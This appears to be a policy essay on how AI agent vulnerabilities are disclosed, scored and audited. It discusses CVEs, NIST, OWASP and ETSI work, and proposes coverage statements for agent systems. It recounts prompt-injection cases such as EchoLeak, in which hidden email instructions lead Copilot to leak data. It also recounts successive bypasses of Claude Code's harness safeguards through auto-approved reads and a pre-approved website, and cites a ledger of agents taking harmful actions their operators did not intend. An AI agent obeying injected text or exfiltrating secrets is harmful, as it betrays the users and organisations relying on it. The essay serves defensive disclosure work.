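The researchers have the stronger case wherever a vendor has changed its product, because the change shows that the product needed fixing and gives users an update to install. The vendors have the better case when nothing will change and the limit really is well known. For the cases in between, the CVE Program already has a more useful test than whether the behaviour was intended. Under that test, CNAs should publish a vulnerability and assign a CVE if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk.

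### EchoLeak and the SQLite tool server

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) shows that a prompt injection can receive a CVE identifier even when customers have nothing to install. Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, it could send internal data out without the employee clicking on anything.

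Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published the CVE in June 2025 with a critical score of 9.3, saying that customers didn't need to do anything. A year earlier, it had promised to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. The flaw was therefore recorded largely because of Microsoft's policy, and a vendor with a different policy might have fixed it without publishing a CVE.

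Trend Micro, another security company, found that Anthropic's SQLite tool server was open to SQL injection, a much more familiar flaw that programmers have long known how to prevent. Anthropic had published the server as an example of how to connect an agent to a database through MCP. An attacker could use the flaw to store instructions in the database, where an agent would later read them.

Trend Micro reported this in June 2025. Anthropic replied that the server was out of scope because it had archived the code on 29 May, and that it planned no fix. By then developers had copied the project more than 5,000 times. Developer C could have built its bug-tracker server from one of those copies, and D would have had no easy way to find out.

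SQL injection is clearly not expected behaviour, so the dispute here was about who still had to maintain the code. Anthropic could fairly say it had offered an example, not a supported product. But under the current CVE rules, CNAs should assign CVEs to flaws in products that no longer receive fixes, and mark them as unsupported. Copies that share the vulnerable code would share the CVE. C's customers could then search for that entry, though it wouldn't fix the flaw.

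### Novee's findings

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Elad Meged of Novee Security, who attacked agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He published his findings in late July 2026 and presented them at Black Hat in August. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own repository with the default settings, so the vendors couldn't blame a careless customer. This also weakens the argument about documented limits, because it is hard to expect a customer to have understood the risk better than vendors whose own projects were exposed.

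Mynavi News reports three flaws in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and Codex, all fixed before Novee published its findings. Meged found the three in Claude Code one after another. Anthropic already ran 23 checks for injected commands, but the first flaw bypassed them. After Anthropic removed the tool that runs commands, Meged extracted secrets using read commands that the harness approved automatically. He later used a website that the harness had approved in advance.

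Anthropic paid bounties across these rounds. Meged told Help Net Security that Anthropic's fixes weren't lazy and that each one closed the hole he had reported. But he also learned from each fix what Anthropic now treated as safe or unsafe, and so where to look next.

He thinks the underlying fault is that a harness classifies an action as safe at one stage, and a later stage relies on that classification when it no longer holds. For example, the code reviewer's harness could approve reading a file as harmless and then post the file's contents in a public comment.

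This is why Meged thinks that paying per finding can hide a design flaw. The vendor pays for one bypass, fixes it and closes the report. After three rounds, the three closed reports look like progress, but the harness still makes the same kind of mistake. CVEs can add to this impression because they also list flaws separately when a developer can fix them separately.

Meged doesn't want vendors to stop paying for individual flaws, and they shouldn't. Each bypass was dangerous, and a vendor that waited for a complete redesign would have left its customers exposed. A vendor could also offer a larger reward for showing that several flaws have one cause, then record that cause in each advisory.

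Google changed how Gemini CLI decides which folders to trust, and OpenAI split the affected workflow into isolated jobs. Meged would go further and have a harness check again when it uses a file, command or website, instead of relying on an earlier approval.

Two of the resulting CVEs are public:

| | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-54316 | CVE-2026-12537 |
| Advisory dated | 17 June 2026 | 24 April 2026 |
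| CVE published | 23 June 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| Assigned by | GitHub | Google Cloud |
| Score | 6.0 (medium) | 10.0 (critical) |
| Fixed in version | 2.1.163 | 0.39.1 |

The Claude Code details come from the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026) and the advisory date from GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). This flaw concerned the website approved in advance. A company that looks only for high and critical scores would also miss it, although it could expose any file or password the agent could read. Mynavi News gives no CVE for the other two flaws in Claude Code.

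Google published its advisory for Gemini CLI 61 days before the CVE. During that time, anyone whose software relied on CVEs alone would have received no warning of a flaw with the highest possible severity score. Many users were probably safe anyway, because Google's GitHub component installs the latest version of Gemini CLI by default. Users who had set it to install an older version needed the warning most.

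The two documents also differ in the weaknesses they cover. The advisory, available through OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), describes two. Gemini CLI automatically trusted the settings in a project folder when it ran without a person present, and in one mode it ignored a customer's detailed list of permitted commands. Google Cloud's description in the CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) covers only an attack through the folder's settings.

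The omission matters because Meged's demonstration involved a restriction that the operator had set and Gemini CLI didn't enforce, which sounds more like the ignored list of commands than the other weakness. Installing version 0.39.1 addresses both, but Google also told users to review their workflows by hand and warned that some might fail silently after the update. Someone who read only the CVE description wouldn't know to check the list of commands.

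The CVE records also don't connect the Claude Code and Gemini CLI flaws. CNAs can label each flaw with a type from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. GitHub gave the Claude Code flaw three types, including an overly permissive list of allowed inputs. Google Cloud gave the Gemini CLI flaw one, improper input validation. The records share no type, so a search by type wouldn't reveal the fault that Meged sees in both.

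A new catalogue entry could cover approvals that a later stage relies on without checking them. CNAs could add the entry to both CVE records without changing what a CVE is, and auditors could use it to search for the same mistake in other vendors' agents.

### New rules on publication and reporting

Google will soon publish some bounty reports automatically. Under the policy in Google's *Expanding Transparency*, a report has to meet all of these conditions:

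- The researcher submitted it on or after 1 December 2026.
- Google's main bounty programme paid at least $10,000 for it.
- At least 30 days have passed since the fix, and at least 7 since Google issued the reward and notified the researcher.
- It wasn't part of a special event or grant that may involve unreleased products.

Guan's report would not have been published under the rule. He went public in April 2026, so he had submitted it long before the starting date. Even if he had waited until December, Google's payment of $1,337 would have been only 13% of the threshold. Anthropic and GitHub also paid him for the same attack, which brings the total to $1,937.

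A payment threshold is a poor way to choose which agent flaws to publish, since payments don't closely match severity. The condition about fixes also excludes anything that Google closes as "Won't Fix", including the report on lasting folder approvals. Google hopes other companies will adopt a similar policy for all rewarded reports, which would be much better than Google's own version. If OpenAI copied the $10,000 threshold instead, no report to its Safety Bug Bounty would qualify for publication at the program's launch maximum payment of $7,500.

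The policy is still an improvement. Google says it now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and published reports would let researchers check what others have already found. They would also explain a flaw in more detail than a CVE record usually does.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell software and connected devices in the EU to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must also inform affected users.

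These duties would probably not have applied to Meged's findings. Under the act, they apply only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, and a researcher's authorized demonstration doesn't count. CISA recorded no exploitation of either flaw when the two CVEs appeared. The reports also go to the authorities, not to a public list that D could search.

From 11 December 2027, the act will deal more directly with quiet fixes. Once an update is available, manufacturers will have to publish information about the vulnerabilities it fixes, including which products are affected and how serious the flaws are. They can delay this in justified cases to give users time to install the update. A downloadable harness like A's would normally fall under the act, but a service that runs entirely on a vendor's servers may not. The act also applies product by product, so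 a manufacturer could meet its duties without telling anyone that a competitor's agent has the same weakness.

Companies are no quicker to explain what their agents do on their own. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger contained 59 incidents on 30 October 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in about 14 incidents (24%) and the exact model and version in about seven (12%).

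This ledger is a security vendor's count of incidents, not vulnerabilities. An agent can do harm without any flaw that would qualify for a CVE, and many vulnerabilities never lead to an incident. The ledger's entries are closer to what the US agencies call control incidents, a category that excludes prompt injection. The ledger also omits incidents that companies haven't disclosed, so the typical delay across all incidents could be longer than 70 days.

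Some of those 70 days may have passed before the company noticed anything, so the figure doesn't show how long companies stayed silent after noticing a problem. The missing details are harder to excuse, because if a company leaves out the model and version, another company that runs the same agent can't tell whether it has the same problem.

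## What a common standard for audit coverage would have to specify

Requiring every incident report to name the model and version would fix that omission. People who ask for a "standard" for agent security sometimes mean a publication rule like this one. They may also mean a list of what auditors must examine, a test for every vendor's agent, or a scale for rating flaws.

With a shared list, an auditor of the code reviewer would have to test the connections between the four owners' parts or admit skipping them. A shared test would let D compare vendors, which D can't do reliably now because most published attack success rates come from different tests.

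A severity scale made for agents would help D decide what to fix first. The related flaws Meged reported in Claude Code and Gemini CLI received very different scores, but D can't tell how much of the difference reflects danger to its own keys. A publication rule would specify who must tell D about a flaw and when.

D would need all four. Nobody can rate a flaw that nobody looked for, and a good test helps D very little if A doesn't say which version was tested. The list matters most for coverage, but most current work concerns controls, identity and scoring.

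### NIST's request and its standards initiative

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared on 8 January, with comments due by 9 March. It covered agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves and excluded ordinary chatbots. It focused on risks that come from the model, such as prompt injection and poisoned training data, and set aside flaws that agents share with other software.

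That division would be a poor basis for an audit list, though it makes sense for research. The flaw in Anthropic's sample SQLite server was ordinary SQL injection, and an attacker could have used it to plant instructions for an agent. An auditor who looked only for the new risks might have missed the flaw.

Two of NIST's questions are directly about the connections between parts. In one, NIST asks what documentation the suppliers of models and components should give to companies that build on them. In the other, it asks how people manage the risks when an agent deals with web services, login systems or other agents. NIST told respondents with little time to concentrate on nine other questions.

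Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 930 comments. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review for the think tank Technology Policy Institute, counts over 80 substantive ones and records which questions each organisation addressed. Google wrote mainly about threats and security practices. OpenAI answered two questions about assessing agents but not the one about suppliers' documentation. Hugging Face, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network did answer that question. So at least two of the largest suppliers said little about what they should give their customers.

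The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than write a new one. Wallsten and Oh Lam also list "standardized evaluation/assessment depth" among the most repeated requests, which would mean agreeing on how thorough an assessment has to be. Google asked for benchmarks made for agents. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a database of AI vulnerabilities like the CVE list.

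Princeton researchers asked for common ways to measure reliability and argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. The arithmetic is similar for resistance to attack, though that is a different property. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a thousand runs, and about 300,000 for less than once in 100,000. If a standard set a target rate but not a number of runs, two auditors could report the same result with very different evidence.

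Riggs and colleagues summarised the responses for NIST and found that commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help people share information and promote standards. NIST had already started promoting standards through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February. The initiative covers voluntary guidelines to inform standards that industry writes, support for open protocols, and research into agent identity and security.

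NIST says its security evaluations under the initiative should inform "consumer comparison", so it has something like a shared test in mind. But the initiative does not seem to have produced a security standard for agents yet. The identity tenets NIST staff published in October are related, but they cover what an agent may access, not who has tested it.

### The control overlays

NIST's control overlays are further along, but not for agents. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. NIST had hoped to publish the first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In a January outline, NIST (2026) moved the first drafts to between April and June, put the volume on agents last of five, and planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

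As of 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed nothing newer than that outline except a change of name. It still described the two agent volumes, one for single agents and one for several agents working together, as "proposed" use cases. The January outline had combined them. D therefore can't use an agent overlay now and may not have a final one before late 2027.

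The January outline shows how NIST intends to work. Its staff match each attack in the agency's catalogue of attacks on AI to controls in SP 800-53. They then identify the controls that a reasonably well-protected organisation should already have, and adapt the selected controls to a particular use, such as predicting when machines will fail or screening job applicants.

For each control, NIST plans to list the stage of the AI system's life, the assumptions, the adaptations and the related attack. The plan has no field for who tested the control, which version they tested or what they found. That omission is reasonable because an overlay tells an organisation what to put in place, but an auditor would need another document to record the evidence.

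The "Information Exchange" control on the proposed list comes close to what the code reviewer needs. It requires an organisation to document how its system connects to others and which side is responsible for what. If NIST carries this control over to agents, D would have to document its connections to A, B and C, but it wouldn't have to test them.

NIST also tells organisations that they can adopt "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as suit them. A vendor could adopt only three controls and truthfully say that it uses NIST's overlays, and its customers would need to ask which controls it had adopted.

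### OWASP's scoring system

OWASP is developing a severity scale, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). In *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, Huang (2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March and describes it as a joint publication with the AIUC-1 certification scheme and other OWASP projects. OWASP also released a document that maps AIVSS to AIUC-1.

*OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an unsigned and unofficial web page, describes a system that starts from CVSS 4.0, the latest version of the usual severity score, and adds factors such as how independently the agent acts and how many tools it can use. The result, like a CVSS score, is a number from 0 to 10. This approach would suit the code reviewer, because a flaw that lets an outsider control the agent is much more dangerous if D has given the agent a token that can change code.

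But if the score depends on the deployment, A can't publish one number that is right for all its customers. A could score the flaw for a few typical installations, such as a reviewer that can only post comments and another that can change code. D would then take the score for the installation most like its own and adjust it. OWASP could define those installations, since otherwise each vendor would have a reason to choose ones where the flaw does little harm.

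A severity scale also can't show that a connection is untested. If nobody has tried to plant instructions in C's tickets, there is no known flaw to score, and a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the connection was safe.

### ETSI and the protocol bodies

ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It based them on a voluntary code of practice that the UK government issued in January 2025, and later made them a formal European Standard. Their 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal.

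ETSI says developers should test what they release, and the organisations that operate AI systems should test them before deployment, with the developers' support. This is closer to an audit of the assembled agent than anything in NIST's January outline. But ETSI doesn't list which connections to test, so D could submit a few pull requests to the finished reviewer, see nothing wrong and consider the duty done.

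The organisations that maintain agent protocols know some of the connections best. Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The Linux Foundation also hosts the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google developed for communication between agents. The Agentic AI Foundation has working groups on governance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response*.

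A protocol specifies how a harness and a tool server exchange messages. Its maintainers can require login checks or signed tool descriptions, but they can't make the text inside a valid message harmless. For example, a ticket from C's server could comply fully with MCP and still contain malicious text.

Identity standards have a similar limit. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes almost two decades of work on standards for authentication and authorisation. Such standards can help C's server establish which agent is calling and what that agent may do, but they don't show the agent whether a stranger wrote the ticket it just received.

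| Work | Who writes it | Does it bind anyone? | Does it cover connections between vendors' parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | NIST | No | It asks about them |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST, with industry | No, it produces voluntary guidelines | Partly, through protocols and identity |
| Control overlays | NIST | No | Agent volumes not yet drafted |
| AIVSS, version 0.8 | An OWASP project | No | It can rate a flaw once somebody finds one |
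| AI security baseline | ETSI | Only if a law or contract requires it | Operators test the system, but without a list of connections |
| MCP and A2A | Projects at the Linux Foundation | Only companies that want compatible products | One kind of connection each |

### Public competitions as a shared test

A shared test is possible, because organisers have already run two large ones. In spring 2025 Gray Swan, working with the UK's AI Security Institute, invited the public to attack 22 models acting as agents in 44 scenarios. Participants tried to make the agents break rules, for example by revealing confidential data. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded.

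A second competition, with results published in 2026, tested only indirect prompt injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer control. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

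The similar averages are a coincidence, since the organisers used different models, scenarios and definitions of success. The range within the second competition is more informative because the models faced the same scenarios, and a 17-fold difference is too large to be due to chance. It is little help in distinguishing models close together in the middle, though, and the vendors have since replaced these models.

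Human attackers could learn from each failure, and fixed tests understate what such adaptive attackers achieve. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, two organisations told NIST of adaptive attacks that beat defences more than 90% of the time.

But competitions are expensive, and a vendor can't wait for hundreds of volunteers before every update. A practical standard might require a large competition once a year and a smaller test of each release, using attacks the vendor hasn't seen. It would also have to specify the number of attempts, what the attacker knows, which safeguards are on and what counts as success.

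The participants attacked models with tools the organisers had chosen. Nobody tried to use a ticket on C's server to extract D's key from a job on B's runner. Even an excellent result in such a competition would cover only a small part of an audit of the code reviewer.

### A coverage statement for the code reviewer

D could see how little of the system has been tested if it had a coverage statement, a table that lists every part and connection with the tests anyone has run on each. The table below is an invented example in which D has asked all its suppliers for their test results and has run one test itself, on a copy of the reviewer with fake secrets. The seven connections are those where parts with different owners interact directly.

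| Part or connection | Tested by | Threats tested | Version | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A | 1,000 known injections | Model 5.1 | Attackers who adapt |
| Harness | A firm that A hired | Forbidden commands | Harness 2.4 | Other companies' tools |
| Platform | B | Access without permission | July release | Accounts that agents use |
| Runner | B | Escape from the job | July release | Theft within the job |
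| Tool server | C | SQL injection, faulty logins | Server 1.8 | Instructions hidden in tickets |
| Configuration | D | Old keys, excess permissions | 3 September | Later changes |
| Harness and platform | D | 300 injections in pull request descriptions | Harness 2.4, July release | Comments and code |
| Harness and runner | Nobody | None | None | Whether the agent can read secrets |
| Harness and tool server | Nobody | None | None | Whether a ticket can redirect the agent |
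| Harness and configuration | Nobody | None | None | Whether the harness enforces D's limits |
| Configuration and platform | Nobody | None | None | Whether D's token allows more than D intended |
| Configuration and runner | Nobody | None | None | Which programs can reach D's keys |
| Configuration and tool server | Nobody | None | None | Whether strangers can file tickets |

Somebody has tested all six parts but only one of the seven connections. A's sales staff could still truthfully tell D that every component has passed a security test. If D counted parts and connections together, it would find tests for seven of 13 rows, or 54%, which sounds like decent progress but hides how few connections have been tested. A standard should therefore require separate figures for parts and connections.

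The version column matters as much as the names. Suppose A releases harness 2.5 the next day and D installs it. The harness test and D's own test now apply to software that D no longer runs. The current version of the reviewer has tests for five of its six parts and none of its seven connections. The harness is involved in four of those connections, so every update to it can put more than half of them in doubt.

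Keeping old results after an update, each labeled with the version it applies to, would be more practical than canceling them all. If A updated its harness weekly, canceling them would leave D's table almost empty. Only the quick checks, such as whether the firewall still blocks forbidden addresses, would be repeated at once. The reader can see from the label that the injection test is three versions old and decide whether that is acceptable.

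Testing all seven connections would still leave the complete paths, from incoming text to outgoing data, untested. Text can reach the model through pull request descriptions and comments, the proposed code, tickets, and replies from C's server. Data can leave through a public comment, a network request, or a call to C. Four ways in and three ways out make 12 paths. At 300 runs per path, D would need 3,600 runs. If each took two minutes, they would take 120 hours of computing time, which many companies could afford. Writing good attacks takes skill and would probably cost far more.

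A full statement would also need columns for the number of attempts, what the attacker could see, which safeguards were on, whether the tester worked for the owner, and why any row is empty. If C refused permission, D can look for another supplier, but if D ran out of money, replacing C wouldn't help.

### Ageing, checklists and small companies

Standards usually take years to write, and agents change much faster. NIST, for example, may finish the agent volume of its overlays almost two years after publishing the outline. A standard that listed particular attacks would be out of date by the time it came out.

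The columns and rows of a coverage statement should go out of date more slowly than the list of threats. A coding agent will probably have a model, a harness, a runner and a configuration for some time, even as attacks change. The maintainers could keep the list of threats in a separate document and update it every few months. OWASP already treats its scoring document as a "living framework" and invites additions. Statements based on different editions of the list aren't fully comparable, so each has to name the edition it used.

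Another objection is that companies will do the minimum. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, warned NIST that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving security. CCIA has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but a vendor could indeed make ten half-hearted attempts to attack each connection and mark them all as tested.

The standard would have to require the number of attempts for each row, because "tested" alone doesn't show how thorough the testing was. Ten failed attacks rule out only a success rate above about 26%, with 95% confidence, while 300 rule out a rate above 1%. Even 300 attempts prove little if the attacks are poor, so an outside auditor should write new attacks for a few randomly chosen rows.

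Unlike an ordinary checklist, a coverage statement also lets a company report that nobody has audited a particular attack surface. That gives companies less reason to claim coverage they don't have. But if customers always rejected suppliers with empty rows, suppliers would again have an incentive to fill those rows with weak tests.

Compliance costs are a greater concern for small companies. ACT, an association of app developers, told NIST not to assume that everyone has the capacity of the largest firms, and was the only respondent to raise the effect on competition directly. Wallsten and Oh Lam agree that these costs weigh more on small firms, but they don't think large firms can currently shape the standard to their own advantage, because companies at many layers of the agent market responded and no single layer dominates. They worry more that NIST will choose one company's design, for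 agent identity for example, and that everyone else will have to adapt to it.

A coverage statement avoids most of that risk because it records tests and doesn't prescribe a design. But it could require a lot of testing, since ten popular harnesses and 1,000 tool servers would make 10,000 combinations. The maintainers of MCP could reduce the work by providing a hostile reference server to test each harness and a reference harness to test each server. That would take 1,010 tests, and C would have to pass only one. These tests would miss some faults that appear in particular combinations, so D would still have to test its own.

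Cybersecurity Dive reported that trade groups asked NIST for reference implementations. They may not have meant hostile ones, but the request shows that companies would welcome shared tools. NIST should also reconsider the assumption in its January outline that organisations already have its moderate set of security controls in place, since many small deployers don't. NIST says it intends to revisit the assumption.

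If D publishes its table, attackers can also learn that nobody has checked whether a ticket can redirect the agent. NIST recognised this risk in its request, asking which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities and how companies could share that information securely. D could keep its table private and show it only to auditors and large customers, since no one else needs to know its permissions.

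Vendors have a weaker case for secrecy. Thousands of customers depend on A's harness, and an attacker can find out whether a common connection is weak by attacking it. A should publish which connections it has tested and on which versions, but withhold details of attacks that still work.

### Who could maintain the standard

NIST has the strongest claim to maintain the list of parts and connections. It has public funding, experience in testing agents and a catalogue that many organisations already use. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a task group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment in NIST's consortium. That group could review a first version of the list. But the overlays are already behind schedule, and NIST has said that finishing them depends on resources.

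ETSI could be a better body to maintain the standard if European regulators wanted to make it binding, since laws and contracts can refer to a European Standard directly. Its formal procedures are slow, but that matters less for a list that should rarely change. Companies outside Europe might be reluctant to follow an ETSI standard, though international suppliers often prefer one set of paperwork.

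OWASP can work faster and has already published several lists of threats, so it is well placed to maintain this one. Its joint release with AIUC-1 calls for some caution, because a standard-setter should keep some distance from a company that earns money from applying the standard. The protocol bodies are the obvious choice for reference servers and harnesses, but they shouldn't decide what counts as a pass, because Anthropic, Google and other vendors helped create those bodies. A public institute could run the shared test and publish the results.

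I expect a division of labour like this would work better than a single maintainer if everyone used the same names for the parts.

Most of this would be voluntary at first, as the trade groups want. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt it would stay voluntary. They expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to require it. A buyer's requirement might help D most. C has little reason to answer one small customer's questions about its server, but it might fill in its rows of the table if a government department refused to buy the product without them.
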